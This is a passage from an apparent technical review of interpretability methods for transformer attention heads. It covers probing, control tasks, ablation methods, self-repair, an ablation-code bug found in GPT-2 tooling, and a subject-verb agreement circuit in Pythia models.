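The random BERT kept its trained word and position embeddings, but all its other weights were random. Its score of 30 shows that the probe can't parse from arbitrary attention maps. This baseline is easy to beat, though, because word vectors enter the formula only as multipliers of attention weights, so they can't help much if the attention is uninformative. The baseline that scored 58 is harder to beat, because much of English grammar is predictable from the two words involved and the distance between them. BERT's attention adds 19 points to that score.

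The score is weak evidence about any single head. If two heads attend to the same words, training can divide the weight between them in almost any way, so a head with a small weight may still have the information.

### Probing what a head writes

In *Roles and Utilization of Attention Heads in Transformer-based Neural Language Models*, Jo and Myaeng (2020) probed the output of each attention head in seven models from the BERT, GPT and ELECTRA families. A head's output is a 64-number weighted average of its value vectors. For each head, they trained a separate linear classifier on each of ten tasks, including predicting whether the subject is plural, how deep the syntactic tree is, and whether two neighbouring words have been swapped.

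Jo and Myaeng then joined the outputs of the 12 best heads in BERT-base, chosen on separate validation data, to make a vector as long as the residual stream. They compared it with the vectors from whole layers:

| Task | Last layer | Best layer | Best 12 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject number | 82.0% | 84.7% | 88.2% |
| Depth of the tree | 29.8% | 31.7% | 38.3% |
| Main phrases of the sentence | 69.8% | 74.7% | 84.2% |
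| Which of 1,000 words occurs | 25.2% | 25.2% | 73.1% |

The chosen heads did better on every task, no doubt partly because they could come from any layer. In most of the models, heads in the lower layers did best on tree depth, those in the middle layers on subject number, and those in the upper layers on swapped words.

Jo and Myaeng also averaged each head's scores over three "syntactic" and five "semantic" tasks and found that heads scoring well on one group tended to score well on the other. They concluded that individual heads handle both kinds of information. The grouping is questionable because it puts subject number among the semantic tasks and swapped words among the syntactic ones, the reverse of how an earlier passage in the paper describes them. The classifiers also read each head at a single position, BERT's opening marker or GPT's last token, so they measure what information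 about the whole sentence a head brings to that position, not whether it links a particular object to its verb.

Neuroscientists have used similar probes to compare BERT with the brain. They took fMRI recordings of 63 people listening to stories, gave BERT-base the transcripts, and averaged each head's output over the words in each 1.5-second scan. For each grammatical relation, they used a linear classifier to predict from one head's output whether a dependent of that kind had occurred during the scan. They used a separate model to predict brain activity from the same outputs.

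Across the 144 heads, those that best revealed certain relations also tended to better predict activity in some of the brain's language areas. In the posterior temporal cortex, this held for direct objects, objects of prepositions and clausal complements, while medial prefrontal areas showed almost no such correlation. The correlation disappeared in a BERT with random weights and when the researchers shuffled output features among the heads of a layer, so it depends on how training divides information among heads.

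In this analysis, the best head for direct objects was head 11 of layer 6, whereas Clark and colleagues found head 10 of layer 8 from attention maps. The results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies apparently used different versions of BERT, and a head can carry information that an object has just occurred without attending from the object to its verb.

### Has the probe learned the task itself?

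A probe's high accuracy is not enough to show that a language model has learned the property being probed. If the model's vectors preserve the whole sentence, a powerful enough probe can extract anything from them that it could have worked out from the sentence itself. The blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* compares this to a neural network recognising objects in photographs, which doesn't show that the camera has learned to recognise them.

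*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed control tasks to measure how well a probe can memorise answers. A control task has the same inputs and possible answers as the real task, but a random rule for each word determines the correct answer. The language model can't have learned these rules in advance, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the words and memorising their rules.

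For part-of-speech tagging, each word in the vocabulary gets one of 45 tags at random and keeps it in every sentence. For dependencies, each word gets one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word, or to the last word. One random draw might give these answers for the sentence from the previous section:

| Word | Real parent | Random rule | Control answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | dog | last word | squirrel |
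| dog | chased | itself | dog |
| a | squirrel | first word | The |
| small | squirrel | last word | squirrel |
| squirrel | chased | first word | The |

"Dog" would attach to itself in every other sentence too. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang tested several probes on ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018:

| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
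|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech | Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Parts of speech | Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependencies | Bilinear (linear in each word's vector) | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependencies | Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

On parts of speech, the linear probe and the larger network are almost equally accurate, but the network can memorise arbitrary tags nearly as well as it predicts real ones. On dependencies, the network is slightly more accurate with the random rules than with English grammar, so its 92.3% accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes.

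Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may come from word identity, which is easier to read there.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, treats high selectivity as a sign that the model encodes the property. This seems too strong, because control tasks have problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so a probe does best by simply memorising each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a probe based on prompting scored 74.5% on the control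 task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real one. This made it the least selective probe in the study, although the study's other tests had suggested the opposite.

Clark and colleagues' attention-only probe is fairly safe from memorisation because it has only two weights per head and doesn't take the words as input. The version with word vectors is less safe, so its score needs to be compared with the baseline of 58. Probes on head outputs are also at risk. A classifier using the outputs of Jo and Myaeng's best 12 heads identified which of 1,000 words was in a sentence 73% of the time, so a probe could use word identity as a shortcut unless the test words differ from the training words.

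### Where syntactic probes fail

Control tasks measure a probe's capacity to memorise, but not whether it has learned a superficial regularity of real language, such as the tendency of related words to be close together. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) looked for such shortcuts in Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. They probed whole-layer vectors rather than individual heads, but their results call for caution with both kinds of probe.

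They used two linear probes, the structural probe and an extension that also predicts the direction and label of each link. The structural probe transforms the word vectors so that the squared distance between two words approximates the number of links between them in the syntactic tree. In "Cats chase mice", the squared distance from "Cats" should be about 1 to "chase" and 2 to "mice". The predicted parse is the spanning tree with the smallest total distance.

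After training the probes on ordinary English text, Diego-Simón and colleagues tested them on 80,000 artificial sentences in which they could vary one factor at a time. Putting adverbs between subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", reduced accuracy on the subject-verb link by about 40 percentage points at a distance of three words. Accuracy also fell with greater depth in the tree. Word predictability had little effect, which suggests that the probes weren't simply relying on common word combinations.

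A single prepositional phrase could cause errors. In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probes tended to link the verb to both "keys" and "cabinet". They did worse when both nouns were singular or both were plural. Earlier research had found the reverse for the models' own predictions, with models more confident of the verb form when the nouns matched. A probe's mistakes are therefore not a reliable guide to the model's.

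Diego-Simón and colleagues offer several explanations: most links in the training text join neighbouring words, the model may encode syntax in a form that no linear probe can read, or the model may represent some structures badly. The probes still did far better than a baseline based on distance alone, so they recover some grammar.

In Vigneaux and colleagues' study, accuracy also fell with distance, steeply over the first few words and then hardly at all. In most of Clark and colleagues' syntactic heads, the dependent attends to its parent. Vigneaux and colleagues conjecture that a head may struggle to do this if the possible parents lie in many different directions in the vector space, which could explain why relations with more varied parents are harder to recover. They did not test this on individual heads.

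### Decodable but not used

A probe can read information that the model makes little use of, as with parts of speech in BERT. Growing awareness of this problem may explain why probing has become less common. Graichen and colleagues counted 27 probing studies of BERT-like models in 2022 and 11 in 2023, after an influential critique of the method.

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) studied the problem using strings of nested brackets, where the correct structure is known exactly. They trained tiny transformers, with two layers and one head per layer, on strings such as `([{}])`. Each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open. After `([{`, the depth is 3 and only the curly bracket can close.

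Linear probes predicted depth from the vectors after the final layer with a correlation of 0.67 in the main model. They predicted the structural distance between brackets less well, with a correlation of 0.35. Sharma and colleagues then removed the directions that the probes used. Removing depth had no effect on accuracy in four harder versions of the task. In the main model, removing the two main distance directions also had no effect, while removing two random directions lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points.

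At a closing bracket, the head in the second layer puts about 98% of its attention on the matching opening bracket. In the harder versions, blocking that link reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link reduced it by 1.4.

When Sharma and colleagues removed the probe directions for depth and distance from the second head's queries and keys, its attention to the matching bracket fell by 0.78 or more. The head apparently uses some of this information to find the bracket. Removing the information after the final layer had little effect, probably because the head had already found the bracket by then.

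A small pilot also used English-like sentences. Each had one subject, up to three distracting nouns in prepositional phrases, and a final verb that had to agree with the subject. Four models trained from different random starting points all reached at least 99.2% accuracy. In three of them, blocking the attention link between subject and verb in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth also used the first layer, and only blocking the link in both layers made its accuracy collapse.

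Sharma and colleagues say that the pilot reproduces the gap between what probes can decode and what the model uses, but the evidence for this is weak. They report how well probes could decode the subject's number and the count of distracting nouns, but they don't report any experiment that removed either from the model. The pilot is better evidence that a specific attention link can be essential for agreement, at least in a two-layer model trained only on that task.

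The gap also appears in a much larger model. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B, using a method that splits the model's internal values into many features. The features that the probe weighted most had only about 12% overlap with the features that drove the model's answers. Removing features that were in both groups changed up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that only the probe used and 1% for random ones.

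Probes can also miss components that affect a model's output, so a low probe score is poor evidence that a component has no role. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the vectors at the objects' positions changed the model's answer, even though probes could recover little about the count from those vectors.

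## Removing heads to test what they do

Ablation tests directly whether a model depends on a head, which attention maps and probes cannot show. Researchers remove the head's contribution from a trained model, run the same inputs again, and measure how much worse the model does. The result can support the third claim on Huang's ladder, that intervening on the head changes the model's behaviour.

### What replaces the head

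To remove a head, we have to decide what to add to the residual stream in its place. The toy head from the first section writes 1.82 at "mice" in "Cats chase mice". Suppose that it writes 1.20 on average at the last word of sentences in some reference set. These are the main options:

| Method | What replaces the head's output | Toy head now writes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | 0 |
| Mean ablation | The head's average output over the reference set | 1.20 |
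| Resample ablation | The head's output on another input, here "Cats often sleep" | 0.67 |
| Learned gate | The head's own output times a learned number from 0 to 1 | 0 to 1.82 |

(In "Cats often sleep" the last word doesn't follow a verb, so the toy head attends equally to all three words and writes 0.67.)

Zero is the simplest replacement for a head's output, but Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, object that it is arbitrary. Later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant. In the toy example, 1.20 of the 1.82 is this constant and 0.62 depends on the sentence. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the 0.62.

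The results of mean ablation depend on which sentences are used to compute the averages. Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". They computed the averages over sentences with three unrelated names. Averages over the original sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, which is part of what the model needs to solve the task.

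Resampling uses a value that the model does produce on another sentence, but that value can carry over misleading information. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) compared methods on randomly chosen neurons inside the heads of two models and found that random resampling did by far the most damage, while zero and mean ablation did similar amounts. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead starts from the mean and searches for the constant that does the least damage.

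The choice between zero and mean ablation sometimes makes little difference. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing Llama 3.1 8B's five most important heads for school mathematics problems lowered its score by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation. In a pilot for *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), however, mean ablation barely distinguished between groups of heads in a small reasoning model. That study used zero ablation instead, and it treats a large effect only as evidence that the model depends on the head "under complete removal".

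Removing a head also changes the input to later heads, which changes where they attend. Aoyama and Wilcox prevent this change in attention by recording all the attention weights in an intact run and reusing them in the ablated run. Their results were similar to those from ordinary zero ablation.

### Pruning a translation model

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) ablated heads and classified what they do. They trained models to translate English into Russian, German and French, and focused on the encoder, which reads the English sentence with 48 heads (six layers of eight). They first ranked the heads by tracing the score of each predicted word back through the network and dividing it among the components that contributed. In each layer, a few heads ranked far above the rest.

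Voita and colleagues looked at the attention maps of these heads and defined three classes:

- A positional head gives its largest weight to the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In practice, this was always the previous or the next token.
- A syntactic head finds a particular grammatical relation at least 10% more accurately than the best fixed offset. They tested subjects, objects, adjectives and adverbs, using an automatic parser as the reference.
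- A rare-word head attends to the least frequent tokens in the sentence.

The accuracy of the best syntactic heads varied with the training text. These are the English–Russian results in one direction, from dependent to parent, with the fixed-offset baseline after the slash:

| Relation | Standard translation data (WMT) | Film and TV subtitles |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | 52% / 35% | 70% / 45% |
| Object | 73% / 41% | 84% / 46% |
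| Adjective modifier | 82% / 72% | 81% / 80% |
| Adverb modifier | 52% / 46% | 42% / 33% |

Voita and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that subject heads do better on subtitles because "I" and "you" are much more common there, so the model must attend to the subject more often to choose the right Russian verb form.

Each of their models had one rare-word head, which was the most important head in the first layer. In the subtitle model, this head attended to the rarest token 66% of the time, not counting sentences made up entirely of very common words.

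To find out whether the other heads mattered, they gave each head a gate $g_h$, a number that multiplies its output and is the same for every sentence. Ideally, training would minimise translation errors plus a penalty for each gate that isn't zero. But a count of open gates changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Voita and colleagues therefore drew each gate at random from a distribution on the range 0 to 1 that can produce exactly 0 or exactly 1, and penalised the probability that the gate is open:

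$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_h P(g_h \neq 0).$$

A larger $\lambda$ closes more gates. Gate training started from a fully trained model and also updated the encoder, but the decoder stayed fixed so that it couldn't take over the functions of the missing heads. Nearly every gate ended up fully open or fully closed.

The subtitle model could lose 44 of its 48 encoder heads at a cost of only 0.25 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that runs from 0 to 100. On the harder WMT data, ten heads were enough to stay within 0.15 BLEU of the full model. When 17 heads remained in the subtitle model, they still included every type of positional, syntactic and rare-word head that the researchers had identified. The specialised heads were the last to go. (Kadem and Zheng describe positional heads as among the least important in this study, but Voita and colleagues report that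 they largely coincided with the most important ones.)

This is good evidence that attending to neighbours and to grammatical relations is useful for translation, but weaker evidence about the heads in the original model, because the encoder kept training while the gates closed. As the number of heads fell, some functions moved to other heads. Positional heads, for example, began to track grammatical relations as well. The four surviving heads may therefore have taken on functions that other heads had before pruning.

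### One head at a time, then many

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed heads, without further training, from a large English–French translation model and a BERT model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

The first experiment was to set one head at a time to zero. Of the 96 heads in the translation model's encoder, only eight made a statistically significant difference when removed, and removing four of those eight improved the translations. Removing any single head lowered the BLEU score by at most 0.53, from a starting score of 36.05. The effects on a second, quite different test set correlated with those on the first at above 0.5, so they are at least partly a stable property of the heads.

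Next, they removed all but one head from a single layer. BERT's performance did not drop significantly for any of its 12 layers, provided that they kept the best head. Most layers of the translation model also worked adequately with one head, but leaving only one in the last layer of attention from decoder to encoder lowered the BLEU score by 13.56 points.

To remove heads from all layers together, Michel and colleagues needed an order of removal, because they couldn't try every combination. They multiplied each head's output by a mask $\xi_h$, which is 1 in the intact model and 0 when the head is gone, and measured how strongly the model's loss $\mathcal{L}$ responds to a small change in the mask:

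$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h} \right| = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \text{head}_h(x)^{\top} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial\, \text{head}_h(x)} \right|.$$

The second form follows from the chain rule, since the mask scales the head's output. Suppose a head writes (2, −1) and the gradient of the loss with respect to that output is (0.3, 0.1). The product is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. If the loss changed linearly as the output was scaled down to zero, removing this head would lower the loss by 0.5, so the head is hurting the model on this input. On another input the product might be −0.5. Without the absolute value, the two would cancel and the head would look irrelevant.

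One forward and one backward pass per input give the score for every head, whereas ablation requires a separate run for each. The score measures the slope near the intact model, so it may not accurately predict the effect of removing a head. Because it is an absolute value, it also does not show whether the head helps or hurts. Researchers have since adapted the score to look for heads that contribute to stereotypes.

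Michel and colleagues removed heads in order of this score, lowest first, and could take out about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's with no noticeable drop in performance. Beyond that, performance fell sharply. Ordering heads by this score also worked better than ordering them by the effect of removing each one alone. So almost any single head could be removed safely, but most of them could not be removed together. This is consistent with Voita and colleagues' results, because their model could keep training and adjust to the missing heads.

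The same researchers repeated the pruning at different stages of training a smaller translation model. In the first two passes through the data, all heads seemed about equally important. By the tenth pass, the model could lose up to 40% of its heads and keep 85–90% of its score.

### Why a removable head may still do something

If two heads do the same job, removing them one at a time makes both look useless. An average score can also hide the effect of a head that matters only in certain sentences. For example, a head for passive auxiliaries could be essential in passive sentences, but removing it could barely change the BLEU score of a whole test set.

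Using sentences about Mary and John, Wang and colleagues found three "name mover" heads in GPT-2 small that attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. When they removed all three at once, the difference between the logits for "Mary" and "John" fell by only 5%. Other heads now promoted the right name, and the researchers called the eight strongest of them backup name movers. Four of the eight had already behaved much like name movers before the removal.

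They guessed that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network and so might encourage it to develop backups. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a seven-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They removed whole attention layers while the model completed factual statements. For middle layers, changes later in the network restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of this came from a later attention layer contributing more. The rest came from late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the leading answer's logit and now lowered it less.

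Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured compensation for single heads on ordinary text. They compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect, meaning what the head itself adds to that logit:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta \text{logit} - \Delta \text{direct effect}.$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the remaining 0.3 is self-repair. Many late heads in several model families showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens the model did better without the head.

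Part of the effect comes from rescaling. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the remaining contributions to the logits grow. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, of which the head supplies 0.5, and removing the head scales up the rest by 2%. The remaining 14.5 becomes 14.79, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, though they treat this figure as rough. They advise against zero ablation because it changes the stream's length the most.

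*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that compensation does not involve the model detecting the damage and responding to it. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron always subtracts 0.7 times whatever the head wrote, for a net contribution of 0.3. If we remove the head, the neuron has nothing to subtract, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The neuron is following the same rule as before, even though it seems to have repaired 0.7 of the damage.

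To test this, Ahmad and colleagues had four models judge whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then varied the true/false signal in these neurons gradually, from its normal value through neutral to its opposite, instead of just removing it. If later components responded only to a large disruption, their contributions should stay flat and then jump. Instead, the contributions of 68 of the 81 components tested changed roughly linearly with the signal. Of these, 52 opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it.

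This account is simpler than one with dedicated backups, and it explains why compensation also occurs without dropout. But most of the evidence comes from one task and from units smaller than heads. In the circuit for Mary and John, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test fit the rule.

Their analysis gives another reason to distrust zero ablation. If a neuron has the value 5 on true statements and 3 on false ones, the neutral value is 4. Setting it to 0 pushes the signal far past the value for "false" instead of erasing it.

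On either account, a small ablation effect is poor evidence that a head does nothing. Rushing and Nanda point out that this matters less for finding the main parts of a circuit, because a few components usually have much larger effects than the rest and still stand out after the model partly compensates for their removal.

### Removing the wrong thing

These tests assume that the code removes the intended head. Huang audited an existing implementation for GPT-2 and found that it did not.

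GPT-2 joins the outputs of a layer's 12 heads end to end, 64 numbers each, and multiplies the resulting 768 numbers by the output matrix. To remove one head, we must set its 64 numbers to zero *before* this multiplication. The faulty code set 64 numbers to zero afterwards, when each number is a mixture of all 12 heads' outputs. The code still runs without an error because the multiplication also produces 768 numbers.

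In a small example, a layer has two heads that each output one number, and the residual stream has width two. Head A outputs 3, and its row of the output matrix is (1, 2). Head B outputs 1, and its row is (4, −1).

| | First channel | Second channel |
|---|---|---|
| Head A writes | 3 | 6 |
| Head B writes | 4 | −1 |
| Intact layer | 7 | 5 |
| Head A removed correctly | 4 | −1 |
| Head A "removed" after the multiplication | 0 | 5 |

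The faulty version leaves two thirds of head A's output and deletes the 4 that came from head B. The formulas in both 2019 studies avoid this problem because they apply the gate or mask to each head separately.

Huang compared the two methods on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of four random words, so that after "tree cup road milk. tree cup road" the answer is "milk". The effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again did not overlap. Huang found the fault in one codebase, so it is unclear how many published results it affects.

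The second problem is how to measure the damage from removing a head, because accuracy can miss it. GPT-2 got 99.5% of the copying problems right. If removing a head lowers the probability of the right word from 0.9 to 0.5, that word is still the most likely one and accuracy doesn't change. On a second task, adding two numbers up to 20, GPT-2 got 0% right, so accuracy could not fall. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the right answer, which falls by 0.59 in the first case and can also show changes on the addition task.

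Huang then used the correct method to select the five heads whose individual removal did the most damage on 100 copying problems, and measured the effect of removing each one on 100 new problems. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average, which divides the probability by about 1.5. The ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same on both sets of problems, with a rank correlation of 0.974.

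Removing the top five of 144 heads should do more damage than removing an average five, and heads in some layers may matter more than others whatever their function. Huang therefore drew 1,000 random sets of five heads from the whole model, and another 1,000 sets with the same number of heads from each layer as the selected set. The layer-matched sets excluded the selected heads. The average effect was 0.029 for the random sets and 0.051 for the layer-matched sets, and none of the 2,000 sets reached the selected set's 0.412. The p-value for each comparison is therefore 1/1,001, or about 0.001.

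These heads matter for copying, but they may matter just as much for everything else, because three of the five are in the first layer, whose output feeds the whole network. To test this, Huang subtracted each head's effect on addition from its effect on copying. The average difference was 0.139 for the selected heads and 0.011 for random sets, with a p-value of 0.078. Huang had committed in advance to one larger run with 500 problems per task, in which the difference shrank to 0.056 and the p-value rose to 0.274. Removing the selected heads still harmed copying more than removing either kind of control.

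The evidence for GPT-2's five heads therefore doesn't support the fourth claim on the ladder, that the heads make a specific causal contribution. The selected heads in DistilGPT2 did pass this test, with a difference of 0.492 (p = 0.001). The GPT-2 result doesn't show that its heads are unspecific either, because the test used only one comparison task, which the model always fails. Huang also used only zero ablation and split the copying problems into two sets only once.

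### Checks for a sound ablation

Anyone who wants to claim that a head has a particular grammatical function should make at least these checks:

1. **Test the code.** Huang's tests confirm that the intervention zeroes one head's slice before the output matrix, leaves every other slice alone, and restores the original output exactly when switched off.
2. **Use a graded measure**, such as log-probability, as well as accuracy.
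3. **Select heads on one set of sentences and measure them on another.** Otherwise some of the effect will come from picking the luckiest heads.
4. **Compare with many random sets from the same layers.** One random set is not enough. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, removing five random heads lowered the score on school mathematics by 6.0% on average, with a standard deviation of 5.8. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) also samples its random heads from particular layers, to see how much the layer alone explains.
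5. **Measure other tasks**, including some on which the model does reasonably well. For a direct-object head, these could be sentences that test subjects or articles.
6. **Try more than one replacement value**, and remove suspected duplicates together. If a head matters only under zero ablation, the cause may be the unnatural value. If it matters only when a second head is also missing, it may be redundant but is not idle.

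## How heads carry grammatical number from subject to verb

A decoder should predict "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". The prompts are a minimal pair that differs only in the second word, but the model predicts the verb at the last word, "cabinet", which is the same in both. Some attention head therefore has to move the subject's number (singular or plural) to that position from "key" or "keys", even though "cabinet" is closer to the verb.

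Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, break the task into three steps. The model must register the subject's number, move it to the position where it predicts the verb, and promote the matching verb form. A full causal account would identify the components responsible for each step and show that changing them changes the verb. Yao and colleagues come close to such an account for one model.

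### Measuring necessity and sufficiency

Their basic measure is the agreement gap, the average log-ratio between the probabilities of two verb forms. Call one sentence of a minimal pair the base $b$, with the correct verb $\ell_b$, and the other the source $s$, with the correct verb $\ell_s$. The gaps on the two sentences are

$$G^{b} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(\ell_b \mid b)}{p(\ell_s \mid b)}\right], \qquad G^{s} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(\ell_b \mid s)}{p(\ell_s \mid s)}\right].$$

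If a model gives "is" a probability of 0.32 and "are" 0.01 after "The key to the cabinet", the gap for that sentence is log 32, or about 3.47. A model that handles agreement well has a positive gap on the base sentence and a negative gap on the source sentence, where the base's verb is wrong.

A set of components $C$ is necessary to the extent that mean ablation closes the gap, and sufficient to the extent that copying in its values from the source sentence moves the gap towards the source's:

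$$\text{Nec}(C) = \frac{G^{b} - G^{C \leftarrow \text{avg}}}{G^{b}}, \qquad \text{Suff}(C) = \frac{G^{b} - G^{C \leftarrow s}}{G^{b} - G^{s}}.$$

These are the results for the circuit that Yao and colleagues finally found in pythia-1b, a one-billion-parameter decoder:

| Run | Agreement gap | Base's verb compared with the other verb |
|---|---|---|
| Base sentence, model intact | +3.48 | about 32 times as likely |
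| Base sentence, circuit at its average | +0.76 | about twice as likely |
| Base sentence, circuit's values from the source | −2.29 | about a tenth as likely |
| Source sentence, model intact | −3.48 | about 1/32 as likely |

The necessity is (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48, or 78%. The sufficiency is (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48), or 83%. So changing this circuit alone is enough to make the model prefer the wrong verb.

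A score of 83% shows that the circuit is sufficient to control the verb when the rest of the model is intact and running, but not that it could produce agreement by itself.

### Agreement stays, the circuit changes

Pythia is a family of open decoder models with checkpoints saved throughout training. Yao and colleagues studied pythia-1b, which has 16 layers with 8 heads each, and ten versions of the smaller pythia-410m with different random seeds. Their main test sentences put a prepositional phrase between subject and verb, as in "The guard near the doctors". They used 400 minimal pairs to find components and another 192 to evaluate them. They counted a pair as correct only if the model preferred the right verb in both sentences.

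At step 512 of 143,000, the models still favored singular verbs regardless of the subject, so all scored below 2%. By step 2,000, pythia-1b scored 99.0% and the median pythia-410m scored 96.9%. Their scores fell slightly by the end of training, to 94.8% and 91.7%. Pythia-1b's remaining errors occurred when the noun near the verb had the opposite number to the subject.

The components behind this behaviour kept changing. Yao and colleagues first looked at neurons, the individual hidden units of the feed-forward blocks. They ranked the neurons at the subject's position with a gradient-based score similar in spirit to the one that Michel and colleagues used for heads. They then estimated how many of the top neurons they needed for both necessity and sufficiency to reach 50%. They also scored each head at the position where the model predicts the verb, taking the lower of its necessity and sufficiency.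 For pythia-1b (counting layers and heads from 0):

| Training step | Neurons needed | Head 15-7 | Head 15-2 | Head 13-7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49.4% | 30.7% | at most 3.5% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

The number of neurons fell by more than 90% in the first 8,000 steps, reached its lowest value at step 18,000, and then rose somewhat. Meanwhile, head 13-7 took over from two heads in the last layer.

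Most of the important neurons stayed the same, but the head that carried most of their effect changed from 15-7 early in training to 13-7 by the end. To measure this for a neuron at the subject, Yao and colleagues replaced its value with the one from the other sentence and recorded the effect on the verb. They then repeated the swap while holding one head's input from that position fixed. Any part of the effect that disappeared must have travelled through that head.

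In eight of the ten pythia-410m seeds, the neuron count fell from between 345 and 766 at step 2,000 to between 6 and 58 at the end of training. In the other two, the count jumped after sudden setbacks in training. One of these two could still handle agreement throughout, so testing only its verbs would not have shown that its final set of 30 neurons included none of the 12 it had needed at step 50,000.

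The leading head also changed in six of the ten seeds. The final leading heads were all in the last third of the network, but their scores ranged from 32% to 88%, and in three seeds no head reached 50%. Models that differ only in their random seed therefore often, but not always, have a single dominant head.

Yao and colleagues don't know why the circuit reorganises. They suggest the early circuit forms from whatever features happen to help and then serves as a scaffold for a smaller, more specialised one.

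### Eighteen neurons and one head

For the final version of pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues assembled a small circuit partly by hand. They took head 13-7 and 21 candidate neurons, then removed three neurons that made little difference. The circuit works in three stages:

1. **At the subject**, ten neurons in layers 1 to 12 respond to plural nouns. One of them has an average value of 3.55 on plural nouns, −0.11 on singular nouns and −0.09 on words that aren't nouns.
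2. **Between positions**, head 13-7 copies the signal to the last word before the verb.
3. **At the last word**, eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 change the probabilities of the verb forms. Three promote the correct form and five oppose it. Mean-ablating the five opponents widens the agreement gap by about a quarter.

The small circuit has a necessity of 78% and a sufficiency of 83%. The full set of components it could have included, head 13-7 plus all the neurons in the same layers and positions, has about 6,000 times as many neurons, but its necessity is only 83% and its sufficiency 88%.

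The head's weighted average of values has 256 dimensions. Yao and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which learns the single direction in this space that best controls the verb. Changing only that direction gives a necessity of 71% and a sufficiency of 71%, slightly more than changing the whole head (67% and 68%). Changing the other 255 dimensions has almost no effect on agreement. For this task, the head therefore writes something much like the single extra coordinate of the toy head in "Cats chase mice".

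The neurons at the subject seem to detect plurals, with singular as the default. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, reach the same conclusion for the much smaller Pythia-70M. They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to split a model's internal vectors into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Removing a plural feature from a plural noun made the model choose singular verbs, while the corresponding singular features had less influence on the verb. They report similar results in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. A singular default would also fit the early Pythia checkpoints, which chose singular verbs for every subject.

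Yao and colleagues found the circuit with one sentence type, so they also tested it on others, including 80 prompts from Wikipedia articles for which they wrote the opposite-number versions themselves:

| Sentence type | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
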